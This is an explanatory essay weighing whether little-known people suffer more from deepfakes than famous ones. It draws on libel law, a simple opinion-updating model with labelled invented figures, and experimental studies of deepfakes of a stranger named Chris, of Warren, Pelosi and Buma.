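# Why little-known people may be most exposed to fabricated media about them

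## What the claim says and how it could be true

Fabricated media are video, audio or images that show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Such fakes are as old as photo retouching, but since the late 2010s AI tools have let people with little skill or money make convincing ones. Fabricated media made or altered with AI are called deepfakes. The person a fake depicts is its target.

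Some people argue that deepfakes do the most harm to people the public knows little about, such as a teacher, a student or a candidate for county office, and that the presidents and film stars who were the focus of much of the early alarm are comparatively safe. People who make this claim often conflate two arguments for it. The reply argument is that little-known people cannot make themselves heard when they deny a fake. The learning argument is that viewers who have no opinion of the target have nothing to weigh against what the fake shows. Either could be true without the other.

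### From libel law to deepfakes

The reply argument is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a U.S. Supreme Court libel case. In 1968 a Chicago policeman shot and killed a youth, whose family hired a lawyer, Elmer Gertz, to sue the policeman. *American Opinion*, a magazine that published the views of the anticommunist John Birch Society, ran an article that called Gertz a "Leninist", implied that he had a criminal record and said he had helped plot to frame the policeman. Gertz had no criminal record and had taken no part in the policeman's prosecution. The managing editor checked none of these claims and knew nothing about Gertz beyond what was in the article.

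A jury awarded Gertz $50,000, but the trial judge set the award aside. Under a 1964 ruling, American public officials could win a libel suit only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court had since extended that rule to "public figures", and the judge applied it to Gertz because the article dealt with a public issue. The Supreme Court overturned this result by five votes to four and ordered a new trial.

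Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, reasoned that a defamed person's first remedy is to contradict the lie. Officials and public figures usually have much better access to the media to do so, which leaves private people "more vulnerable to injury". Powell gave more weight to a moral point, that people who seek office or push themselves into a public controversy accept a risk of attack that private people have not. States could therefore let private people win by proving a lesser fault than actual malice, such as negligence, but those who proved only the lesser fault could collect only for actual injury. In deciding that Gertz was a private person, the majority noted that none of the prospective jurors had heard of him.

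Powell's argument concerns what happens after a lie is published. He did not argue that readers believe a lie more readily when they know nothing about its subject, although the managing editor, who knew nothing about Gertz, would have been a good example. He also conceded in a footnote that a reply seldom undoes the harm. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that a denial rarely overtakes the original charge, even for very prominent people. When the official is a "minor functionary", he said, the argument that officials can reply "loses all of its force", because such a person gets a hearing only if the media happen to stay interested. Brennan offered this as a reason not to treat public and private people differently. By the same reasoning, Powell's arrangement works worst for minor public figures. A candidate for a school board has accepted the risk, in Powell's view, by seeking office,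 but has hardly more access to newspapers or television than Gertz had.

Chesney and Citron (2019) extended the worry to AI in *Deep Fakes*, a law review article. They open with Emma González, a student who survived the February 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and became a prominent voice for gun control. Someone took a still from a video of her tearing up a sheet with a bullseye on it and altered it so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution. The altered picture went viral, and many people believed it. Chesney and Citron say the damage was limited because the genuine image was already in wide circulation, the fake was crude, and national interest in the Parkland students was so intense that journalists took the time to debunk it. Most private people could not count on having a well-known original or attentive journalists. The article's hypothetical victims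 include a worker who loses a promotion because of a rival's fake, and people who pay a blackmailer because they reasonably doubt that they could debunk a fake, or do it fast enough.

By 2024 politicians were making the learning argument as well. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Associated Press for a report on AI in local elections that voters unfamiliar with the candidates could be more open to believing false information, a problem that grows as local news outlets close (Swenson, Merica and Burke 2024, *'Congress is pathetic'*). He said fakes in high-profile races are easier to catch. When an AI-made robocall imitated President Joe Biden to keep New Hampshire voters from the polls, journalists reported it quickly and the people behind it faced serious consequences. Others in the same report repeated the reply argument. Zelly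 Martin, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, asked what recourse local candidates have compared with Biden and Donald Trump.

These worries best fit low-profile races, usually for local or lesser offices, in which most voters know little about the candidates. Challengers tend to have lower name recognition than incumbents, who already hold the office, meaning that a smaller share of voters has heard of them. Swenson and colleagues describe one such challenger, Glenn Cook, who ran against a sitting state representative in southeastern Georgia with much less money and a less familiar name. But Cook was using AI in his own campaign, not being harmed by it. A clone of his voice read out his policy positions on a podcast while he knocked on doors. By February 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) was reporting AI fakes in races for the state legislature, but the candidate under attack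 in the case it described was the incumbent.

All of this is informed opinion. Warner offered a conjecture about voters, Powell made a generalization about access to the press that Brennan called unproved, and Chesney and Citron wrote mostly about harms that had not yet happened.

### Five meanings of "exposed"

The claim is hard to test partly because "exposed" can mean at least five things, and a person can be highly exposed in one sense but much less so in another.

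*Being chosen as a target.* Famous people are frequent targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that people had put the actor Scarlett Johansson's face into dozens of graphic sex scenes within a year. Cheap tools have since widened the pool of targets. According to 404 Media's *'I Want to Make You Immortal'*, stars draw groups of makers who trade techniques, whereas Joanne Chew, a working actor with a modest following, drew one obsessive man who at his peak had an album of more than 2,000 items. Frequent targets can still win elections. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in a US midterm election, won a Senate seat in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

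*Being believed guilty* here means the share of viewers who conclude that the target really did what the fake shows. It depends first on the false acceptance rate, which is the share of fake clips that viewers take for genuine. Even obvious parody fools some viewers. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that busy people scroll past the clues and mistake parody for the real thing.

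Researchers usually report the change in opinion per viewer as an effect size. This is the difference between the averages of two groups, such as people who saw a fake and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. They write it d or δ, and by convention call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The change doesn't depend only on whether viewers believe the clip, because a viewer may believe it and not mind what it shows, or disbelieve it and still like the target less.

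An effect size does not measure how many people saw a fake. A fake can greatly change the opinions of forty people or barely change those of forty million.

*The power to recover* is the ability to get a fake taken down, and a denial to the people who saw it, in time to matter. Before the French presidential election of 2017, Russian operatives dumped stolen and altered documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. According to Chesney and Citron, the operation failed partly because the timing left his team and the media long enough to expose its flaws. Chew had no comparable team. When she complained to YouTube about a channel full of sexual fakes of her, it answered that it could find no violation of its privacy guidelines. Money does not guarantee recovery, though. The Mary Sue, an entertainment site, quotes Johansson calling legal action "a useless pursuit". Even when people accept a denial,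 the false information may go on affecting their judgement, an effect that psychologists call continued influence.

Powell was writing about the power to recover, and Warner's remark was about being believed. Neither considered how many people see the fabricated media, and famous people are usually worse off on that measure.

### A simple model of learning

Warner did not put his conjecture as a formula, but a standard one from statistics fits it. Let a viewer's opinion of the target be a number from −10 (loathing) to +10 (admiration), and let the fake carry a message that implies some other number. Then:

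new opinion = old opinion + w × (message − old opinion), with w = s/(k + s)

Here k is the weight of the viewer's prior knowledge and beliefs about the target, and s is the weight the viewer gives to the message. The fraction w is how far the viewer's opinion moves towards the message. If k is zero, w is 1 and the viewer adopts the message, as the editor of American Opinion did with Gertz. If s is zero, because the viewer gives the fake no credit, w is zero and the opinion doesn't change.

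With s set to 1 in the formula, a viewer's opinion is the average of all the impressions they have collected. The fake is the fiftieth impression of a target with k = 49 but only the fifth of a target with k = 4, so it shifts the average much more in the second case.

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that viewers rate both targets at +2 and the fake implies −8, ten points lower. For the famous target w is 1/50, so each viewer's opinion falls by 0.2 points. For the unknown target w is 1/5, so it falls by 2 points. If opinions in the population had a standard deviation of 2 points, those losses would be effect sizes of 0.1 and 1.0, one negligible and the other large. The learning argument thus predicts a larger loss for the unknown target even when the two fakes are equally convincing and the two targets equally well liked. Experiments on first impressions of a stranger test the case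 where k is close to zero. The main example is *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, by Hughes, Fried and colleagues. The 2020 presidential race offers a test with real voters, since the public knew Trump better than it knew Biden.

The comparison changes once we account for how many people see each fake. Suppose a million people see the fake of the famous target, out of a relevant public of 150 million (roughly a national electorate), while 10,000 see the fake of the unknown target, out of a relevant public of 50,000, such as the voters of one town.

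| Invented figures | Famous target | Unknown target |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of prior knowledge (k) | 49 | 4 |
| Loss per viewer | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Viewers | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Total loss | 200,000 points | 20,000 points |
| Relevant public | 150 million | 50,000 |
| Average loss across the relevant public | about 0.001 points | 0.4 points |

The unknown target loses ten times as much per viewer, but the famous target loses ten times as much in total because their fake has a hundred times as many viewers. Averaged over the people whose opinion matters to each target, the unknown target's loss is 300 times larger, because the loss per viewer is ten times larger and the fake reached a fifth of the town but less than one percent of the country. The difference in reach arises because a small public is easier to saturate, which has nothing to do with psychology.

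So the answer depends on the measure, and the right measure depends on the harm. For an election, the natural measure is the average across the electorate, though a loss of 0.4 points on a twenty-point scale would change few votes except among people close to undecided. For a private person, the audience that matters may be very small. Chesney and Citron cite a 2009 Microsoft study in which more than 90 percent of employers used search results in judging applicants. A fake can do its damage if a single recruiter finds it, and an average over a whole town would hide that damage.

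Powell's argument about replies can be added to the same arithmetic. Suppose that a denial restores the old opinion of everyone who hears it, but that the famous target's denial reaches 80 percent of those who saw the fake and the unknown target's reaches 10 percent. The average loss among viewers is now 0.04 points for the famous target and 1.8 for the unknown one, so the gap has grown from tenfold to 45-fold. The famous target still loses more in total, 40,000 points against 18,000, but that gap is smaller than before. If Brennan was right that denials rarely catch up with fakes, these figures overstate how much denials help.

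### What could break the model

In a partisan election, voters who have never heard of a candidate still see the party on the ballot, so the model is wrong to assume they know almost nothing. Party is a voting shortcut, a cue that voters use in place of detailed information, and in the model it counts as prior knowledge. If the label adds 15 to the unknown target's k of 4, w drops from 1/5 to 1/20 and the loss per viewer from 2 points to 0.5. The label also changes the voter's starting opinion. A voter who dislikes the party may already rate the candidate at −6, so a fake that implies −8 can lower that rating only slightly. If the learning argument is right, the effect it predicts should be clearest where the party label gives voters no help, as in a primary, where every candidate has the same label, or in a nonpartisan local race.

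The worked example set the weight of the message, s, at 1 for both targets, but it may differ between them. A known record can make a fake look implausible. Johansson thought this protected her. In remarks quoted by Refinery29 (2019), she said the sexual fakes did not affect her as much "because people assume it's not actually me". If a famous target's record cuts s to 0.1, the loss per viewer falls from 0.2 points to about 0.02, which strengthens the case for the claim. But one of the fakes she was talking about was falsely described as real leaked footage and drew more than 1.5 million views on a single site, and presumably some of those viewers believed the description. A record can also make a fake more believable, if the fake shows a politician doing what opponents already believe the politician does. Nor does knowing a face guarantee that a viewer can spot a forgery of it. In the experiment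 that *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports, participants were worse at spotting fakes of well-known celebrities than fakes of lesser-known ones.

The deepest problem with the model is that a fake can do harm even when nobody believes it. In the model, a viewer who is certain that a clip is fake sets s to zero and does not change their view. But Hughes and colleagues found that viewers who had correctly recognized a deepfake still shifted their attitudes towards the man in it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave voters with negative feelings even when they recognize the ad as synthetic. The model could account for this much by letting s stay above zero for a clip that nobody believes.

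The table cannot account for harm that does not depend on a viewer's opinion. In every row, a fake that nobody has watched does the target no harm. Some of the videos that carried Chew's full name still had no views on YouTube six hours after their upload. Chew told 404 Media that after discovering the material she "literally felt buried", that she had become wary of men because her harasser could be anyone, and that she feared what a background check for an office job might turn up. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized some of these harms in 1974, when it included humiliation and mental anguish, along with damage to reputation, among its examples of the actual injury for which a private person may collect damages.

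## An unknown man called Chris: seven experiments on first impressions

The learning argument is simplest when the target is a complete stranger. Hughes and colleagues came close to this case in seven preregistered experiments, whose plans they recorded before collecting the data. They introduced 2,558 people to an unfamiliar man called Chris and gave each of them one clip to judge him by.

Some participants watched a clip in which Chris said very good things about himself, and others watched one in which he said very bad things. In the first two experiments, the clips were genuine recordings of the man speaking those words. Participants watched one clip on YouTube, then reported how much they liked Chris and how they would behave towards him.

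They also took an Implicit Association Test, a fast sorting task on a keyboard. In the standard version, a person's face shares a key with words such as "pleasant" in some rounds and words such as "awful" in others. Someone who sorts faster when Chris shares a key with "pleasant" gets a positive score. Psychologists call the result an implicit attitude, a liking or dislike inferred from response speed rather than from what a person reports.

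The other five experiments used deepfakes. In one, the team imitated a forger who reuses a target's own statements from another context. They took the clip of Chris saying good things, fitted a 3D model to his head, and generated new face and mouth movements so that he seemed to say the bad things. They made the flattering fake the same way, starting from the bad clip. Two more experiments imitated a forger who needs the target to say something he has never said, so the team used footage of a different speaker to work out how the head should move. The last two used only audio, with a clone of Chris's voice.

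| Clip | Self-reported attitude (δ) | Implicit attitude (δ) | Intentions (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video | 2.60 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| Deepfake video, reused statements | 2.24 | 1.16 | not given |
| Deepfake video, new statements | 2.35 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| Deepfake audio | 3.21 | 1.41 | 3.06 |

These are very large effects in a field where 0.8 counts as large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a δ of 2.3 would mean about 99 percent of people who met the good Chris liked him more than the average person who met the bad Chris did.

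The team estimated that the fakes, despite small visible or audible flaws, were 91 percent as effective as genuine clips at changing self-reported attitudes, 97 percent as effective for implicit attitudes and 98 percent for intentions. The margins of error are wide (76 to 121 percent for implicit attitudes), so the fakes may have been somewhat weaker, but not much weaker.

### Viewers who spotted the fake

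Forty-four percent of participants had not known such fakes were possible. Even after an explanation, participants correctly judged whether their own clip was fake only 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Those who already knew about deepfakes were nearly twice as likely to spot one.

Recognizing the deepfake hardly changed what people thought of Chris. Among participants who correctly recognized it, δ was 2.18 for self-reported attitudes and 1.37 for implicit attitudes, about the same as for everyone who was exposed to a deepfake. Among those who both knew about deepfakes beforehand and recognized this one, the values were 1.98 and 1.35.

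There are two reasons to discount this result a little. If viewers made mistakes equally often in both directions, 68 percent of those who saw a fake called it fake, but so did 32 percent of those who saw a genuine clip. Almost half of the correctly identified fakes could then have come from viewers who would have called any clip fake. The explanation of deepfakes also seems to have come after the clip, so some participants may have formed their opinion of Chris first and decided the clip was fake only when asked.

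But the model gives a reason to expect something like this result even from viewers with real doubts. Doubt lowers s, the weight of the message, but when k, the weight of prior knowledge, is tiny, even a small s moves the opinion a long way. For Chris, k might be 0.1, representing the vague expectations people have of any stranger. If doubt then cuts s from 1 to 0.1, the fraction w falls only from 0.91 to 0.5, whereas for a famous target it falls about tenfold. If the model is right, doubt protects well-known people much better than it protects strangers. Hughes and colleagues did not test a well-known person with the same procedure, so we can't tell from their data whether the model is right.

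### A good Chris and a bad Chris

The reported effect sizes almost certainly overstate what one smear does. Hughes and colleagues describe participants meeting either a good Chris or a bad one, with no neutral group, so each δ appears to measure the full difference between the two. A real smear starts from people's existing opinion of the target, which for a stranger is presumably somewhere in the middle. If that is halfway, a δ of 2.3 shrinks to about 1.15 for a single smear, which is still large.

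*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) did include a baseline. In two of its three experiments, participants in the United States watched a one-minute clip of John Carter, a fictional local government official. He appeared to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting he had taken a bribe. Some participants saw a deepfake, made by swapping one actor's face for another's. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

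Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the control group averaged −0.29, close to "impossible to say", and participants who saw the deepfake without any warning averaged 2.14. Clark and Lewandowsky give no effect size for that difference, but their other comparisons suggest a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which would put the effect at roughly 1.6 standard deviations. Belief in guilt differs from dislike, so the figure does not apply directly to Chris, but it suggests that one fake can move opinion of an unknown official far from neutral.

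Clark and Lewandowsky's results for viewers who know a clip is fake are less bleak than those of Hughes and colleagues. When a notice before the clip identified it as a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 0.62, so the warning removed about three-fifths of the effect. Even so, 16 of the 34 people who got that warning concluded from the video that Carter was guilty, compared with 5 of 48 in the control group. In the first experiment, people who had the warning also rated Carter 1.3 points less suitable for a public post than the control group did, on the seven-point scale. One complication is that Carter and the fake were both fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some participants may have lost track of which parts of the story were supposed to be false.

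### What the Chris experiments leave open

Hughes and colleagues compared deepfakes with genuine clips but not with simpler kinds of lie. A written rumour that Chris had said terrible things might have done nearly as much damage. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed studies and found only six that made this sort of comparison. The results conflicted. In two, deepfakes were no better than plain text at planting false memories, while in two others viewers found deepfakes more credible than text.

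Participants rated Chris soon after they met him, so the experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts. Ching and colleagues found the same timing in every study they reviewed. The effect may fade within a day, or it may grow, since people sometimes remember a message after forgetting why they distrusted it. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect.

Participants also had no information about Chris to weigh against what they were shown. A parent who sees a clip of a teacher ranting can ask other parents, or remember how the teacher behaved at the last school meeting. Participants had no memories of Chris and could not ask anyone who knew him. This accurately reflects how a recruiter learns about an applicant through a search engine, but it is a poor model of how a small town knows its mayor.

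The paper by Hughes and colleagues has circulated as a preprint since 2021 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The US Department of Energy's record of it lists the journal as "TBD". The team repeated its own finding in Experiment 6, which was larger, but no outside group appears to have rerun the Chris procedure.

### Why the first thing people learn counts for so much

Long before anyone could fake a video, psychologists had good reason to think a single early item could dominate an impression. In 1946 Solomon Asch read participants a list of adjectives describing a person. A list that began with "intelligent" and ended with "envious" left a better impression than the same adjectives in reverse order. Asch thought listeners formed an impression from the first words and interpreted the later ones to fit it.

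An early impression can also return after people learn something that contradicts it. *A second chance for first impressions* reports experiments in which participants learned something good or bad about a face in one context, then learned contrary information in a second. When healthy participants saw the face in a third context, their ratings again followed what they had learned first.

Most damaging fakes gain extra force from their subject matter. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* summarizes research finding that people forming an impression look for moral information first, and that moral traits influence the overall impression more than competence or warmth does. A bribe or a racist outburst is moral information. In the Chris and Carter clips, it also seemed to come directly from the target, which makes it hard to attribute to a malicious source.

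The psychologists Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson tested how much one immoral act can change people's impression of a man called Bob. Ferguson also co-wrote the Chris paper. Participants first learned about 100 of Bob's actions, which made him look consistently decent. Then they learned that he had recently mutilated a small, defenceless animal. Their implicit attitude towards Bob went from positive to negative at once.

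The simple version of the learning model cannot produce that result. If every item had the same weight, the 101st would move opinion only about one percent of the way toward the rating it implied. Suppose each good act implied a rating of +5 and the cruelty implied −10. The cruel act would need more weight than 50 of the good ones to pull the average below zero. So a long good record protects a person less than the model's k suggests, at least when the accusation is vile and people believe it. Cone and Calanchini (2021) discuss that experiment in *A Process Dissociation Model of Implicit Rapid Revision* and add that the same rapid change occurs for highly familiar, well-liked people. This is a problem for the claim that little-known people are the most exposed, because a believed fake could also ruin a beloved celebrity.

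Cone and Calanchini's own experiment had a milder result. Their 350 participants learned about Bob from 50 statements, 25 describing kind acts that were typical of him and 25 describing unkind acts that were not. Half the participants then read that Bob had a recent conviction for child molestation, and the other half that he had bought a soda. On the Implicit Association Test, where a score of zero is neutral, the soda group averaged 0.53 and the conviction group 0.16, an effect size of 0.68. The conviction removed about 70 percent of Bob's advantage over a neutral stranger, but it did not make the average reaction negative. Prior knowledge partly protected him, even though participants had learned it only a few minutes earlier about a man in a photograph. Knowledge gained from watching a senator for twenty years might offer more protection.

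### Undoing a first impression

An obvious objection is that if one clip is enough to make people dislike Chris, one good reply should be enough to make them like him again. In the model, an unknown person's reputation would also be easy to repair. After a single clip with a weight of 1, a viewer's prior knowledge of Chris has a weight of only about 1, so a second message of equal weight moves opinion halfway back. The average of fifty impressions is much harder to shift in either direction.

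Whether people work like this depends on the kind of new information they get. *When and How Implicit First Impressions Can Be Updated*, a review of this research, describes three kinds that can change an implicit impression quickly: information that reveals a great deal about the person, information that people believe, and information that changes the meaning of what they learned before.

Good deeds alone are not very effective at reversing dislike. In *How Does Reinterpretation Influence Our First Impressions?*, Mann and Ferguson (2016) describe participants who moderately disliked a man and then learned that he had donated a kidney to a child he did not know. Their implicit dislike shrank but did not turn into liking. One cruel act, however, had been enough to overturn a good reputation.

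This asymmetry may arise partly because researchers have often compared rare, extreme wrongs with everyday kindnesses, as Scientific American's *Bad First Impressions Are Not Set in Stone* points out in an account of work by the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues. In three of their experiments, 336 participants followed two people who each made 50 decisions about giving someone electric shocks for money. One demanded more money per shock than the average person and the other less, so the good and bad behaviour were evenly matched. Participants rated the person who demanded less as nastier, but they were less sure of that rating and changed their predictions about that person more readily. This suggests that bad impressions are provisional, which should help someone whom a fake shows being a little greedy or rude. It is less help against a fake of something monstrous, which a forger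 who wants to ruin somebody has every reason to make.

Doubting the source of damaging information can also limit its effect. *Source credibility is key to derailing fake news* (2019), a Cornell University release, describes experiments by Cone and colleagues on a likeable man called Kevin. When damaging information about him came from a friend of his ex-girlfriend, participants' attitudes and automatic reactions to him stayed positive. This held even when they had believed the information at first and only later learned that its source was questionable.

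Kevin's case seems hard to reconcile with Chris's, since people who recognized the fake Chris still judged him by it. The two experiments differ in several ways, and a video may be harder to dismiss than a sentence. The difference that matters for the learning argument is that participants who rejected the story about Kevin could return to their good opinion of him, whereas those who rejected the clip of Chris had no earlier opinion to return to. If that explains the different results, a good reputation is most useful when people learn that a fake is fake. Nobody has tested this directly, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could do so by giving some viewers fifty facts about Chris before they see the deepfake.

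For a stranger with no such reputation, a bare correction may not be enough. *Can we undo our first impressions*, an article by Thomas Mann for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes an experiment in which participants read that one group of people had massacred another. The experimenters then said they had mixed up the groups' names. Participants immediately switched which group they said they liked, but their implicit reactions barely changed.

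Mann and Ferguson found a better way to reverse a bad first impression. Their participants read about Francis West, who broke into his neighbours' homes, caused a lot of damage and took precious things from the bedrooms. Participants disliked him on both explicit and implicit measures. Then they learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were the neighbours' children, and both measures turned positive. When participants read instead that he had jumped onto subway tracks to save a baby, an act that people in a pilot test had rated just as good, some implicit dislike remained. Learning about the fire worked better because it explained the break-ins. However, Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022), in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, found that after this kind of reversal people liked the person but still associated him with threat.

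A fake can't have quite the same kind of innocent explanation as West's break-ins, because the target never did what it shows. The nearest equivalent is probably an account of who made the clip and why, which gives viewers something to put in place of the accusation. *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* reports encouraging results from ten experiments with 3,103 participants. Both reinterpretation and a denial combined with replacement information turned implicit dislike of a stranger into liking, and the change was just as strong two days later. Unrelated bad news after those two days brought the negative reaction back, but it was no stronger than the reaction of people who had heard only good things about the stranger, or nothing at all.

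Changes in impressions can last longer than that. In the three studies reported in *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People*, new evidence about both strangers and familiar people could still affect implicit impressions weeks or months later. The effect of a convincing exoneration could therefore last, but so could the effect of a fake if viewers believe it and never hear the exoneration.

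The experiments on reversal made it much easier to reach people with a correction than it is in life. The researchers gave the second half of the story to the same people who had read the first half, usually in the same session, and those people had agreed to pay attention. When a fake clip of someone spreads through a school or an office by group chat, that person does not know who has seen it, and the people who enjoyed it have little reason to read a long explanation of how it was made.

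## Fakes of well-known politicians: Warren, Pelosi and Buma

By the autumn of 2020, most Americans who followed politics had made up their minds about Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts senator who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination that year. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested how an invented scandal could still affect opinions of her, using two experiments on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people.

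The three political scientists hired a professional Warren impersonator and filmed her in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos. To write believable lines for her, they studied Warren's own statements and the "hot mic" scandals of other Democrats, in which a microphone picked up remarks the politician thought were private. They then turned the footage into deepfakes of Warren.

In the first experiment, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained the scandal, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a comedy skit that made clear the speaker was an impersonator. Others contained a genuine attack ad against Warren, and a control group saw only the real stories.

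The video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In an early version of the paper, 30 percent of the people who saw the skit thought the scandal was probably real, compared with 47 percent of those who saw the video, according to Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism. So perhaps two-thirds of the people the video deceived would have believed the scandal without a convincing forgery.

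The video made people like Warren slightly less. In the early version, viewers rated her 4.5 points lower than the control group did on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). If the six groups were about equal in size, that is an effect size of roughly 0.13, below the usual threshold for a small effect. The video did not hurt her significantly more than the genuine attack ad did.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the scandal, as were people who scored high on a measure of sexism. People who knew a lot about politics believed it about as often as people who knew little. This is only weak evidence against the idea that prior knowledge protects a target, because general knowledge of politics is not the same as knowledge of Warren. The team had also written the scandal to fit her, so even someone who knew all her speeches would have found little in it to object to.

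### A five-second joke about the crucifixion

Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, tested a deepfake of an unnamed leading politician of the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democrats. In it he says on a television show, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it," a line they chose because it should offend his own voters. In October 2019, 278 people watched either the fake or the genuine clip it was based on, then rated him on nine qualities, such as competence and honesty, using a 7-point scale.

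People who saw the fake rated Buma 4.31 on average, compared with 4.62 among people who saw the genuine clip, an effect size of about 0.3. Their ratings of his party did not differ significantly. Dobber and colleagues admit that his mouth sometimes moved like a ventriloquist's dummy. Even so, of the 84 people who found the fake hard to believe, only 12 suggested that someone had manipulated it. Others said they found politicians in general hard to believe.

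The five-second fake of Buma required about 25 hours of public video of him and 12 hours of his voice. Few private people have that much footage of themselves, so in 2019 a forger using this method needed a famous target. Being little known gave people some protection then, but that protection has weakened as the tools have improved.

People who had voted for the CDA in the previous five years seemed unaffected by the fake. They averaged 4.89 after the fake and 4.95 after the genuine clip, while other voters averaged 4.12 and 4.54. Dobber and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence to protect existing beliefs. But the comparison included only 60 CDA voters, and the margin of error on their difference is about half a point in either direction, so the fake may have affected them as much as everyone else. Among the 24 who were also very religious,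 the fake did appear to do harm. Those who saw it averaged 4.72, and those who saw the genuine clip averaged 5.43. Both results are weak evidence because the groups were so small.

### A predictable record makes fakes harder to believe

In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) varied how well the words fitted the politician, which neither of these teams did. In July 2022 they showed 601 Americans one of four videos of Nancy Pelosi, who was then Speaker of the House of Representatives. One was genuine. In a plausible fake, she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, as she had often done in reality. In two implausible fakes, she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. The four videos had the same background, tone and length.

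The researchers thought that asking whether a clip was real would make viewers suspicious, so they asked only for people's thoughts about the video and sorted the written answers afterwards. The false acceptance rate was 69.6 percent for the plausible fake and 38.5 percent for the implausible ones. About a fifth of those who saw an implausible fake were sure it was fake, compared with under 4 percent for the plausible one. The most common reason for doubting the implausible fakes, mentioned by 47 percent, was that the speech did not match Pelosi's known views. Only 6 percent gave that reason for doubting the plausible one.

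Pelosi's record protected her even among people who despised her. "I don't believe for a second that she would say something like this," wrote one participant, who added that Pelosi had no respect for Trump or the country. Democrats and Republicans were equally good at spotting the fakes. Being predictable seems to protect a politician here, whether or not people like the behavior they expect.

In the second experiment by Barari and colleagues, participants sorted eight news clips into real and fake. Only 21 percent recognized a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent recognized one in which Trump announced his resignation before the election. Viewers could tell the Trump clip was fake without studying his lips because they knew he was still president.

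A forger can get around a public record by inventing private conduct. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes an audio fake that went viral in Slovakia in September 2023, in which Michal Šimečka, leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election. Šimečka's speeches could not refute the clip, because a politician who planned to rig an election would be unlikely to say so in public. The hot-mic format of the Warren scandal worked the same way. A long public record may be much less useful against fakes like these than it was to Pelosi.

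An unknown person has no such record for a fake to contradict. Hameleers and colleagues suggest that future research should ask whether viewers would miss implausible statements more often if the politician were less well known or had less consistent views. The learning argument implies that they would. But viewers can also use a stranger's job to judge whether a clip is plausible. Most people would doubt a clip of a town treasurer casually telling the council how she steals from it, even if they had never heard of her.

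### Harm from fakes that few people believe

A fake can harm a famous person even when it is hard to believe. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands on deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. A fake with plausible content was much more credible than the implausible ones but did less damage to the politician's standing.

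The learning model can explain this. Suppose viewers rate a famous politician at +2 and their prior knowledge has a weight of 49. A plausible fake that implies a rating of +1 and gets a full weight of 1 lowers their rating by 0.02 points. An implausible fake that implies −8 lowers it by 0.05 points, even if viewers give it only a quarter of that weight. A plausible fake is believable because it resembles what people already know, so it gives them little reason to change their opinion.

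Hameleers and three other researchers ran a longer experiment, published as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the two countries three times within a week in 2021. Petrova (2026) writes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants saw either a genuine political address or a fake one. The American fake made Pelosi seem to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech about protecting Dutch traditions from foreign influences.

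Viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine addresses, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell on average. That drop doesn't establish that people who knew the clip was fake thought less of the politician. If 40 percent of viewers believed a fake and each lowered their rating by one point, the average would fall by 0.4 points even if no one else changed their rating. The Chris experiments are better evidence on this, because Hughes and colleagues looked separately at the people who had recognized the deepfake.

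The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician beforehand, whereas the CDA voters in Dobber's study seemed unaffected. The model can produce either result. Supporters usually know more about a politician, which reduces the influence of any one clip, but their opinion also starts higher and can drop further. If both sides know the target equally well (again a weight of 49), a fake that implies −8 lowers the rating of a supporter who starts at +6 by 0.28 points, and that of an opponent who starts at −7 by only 0.02 points. An unknown challenger has few devoted supporters, so obscurity may limit the harm in this respect.

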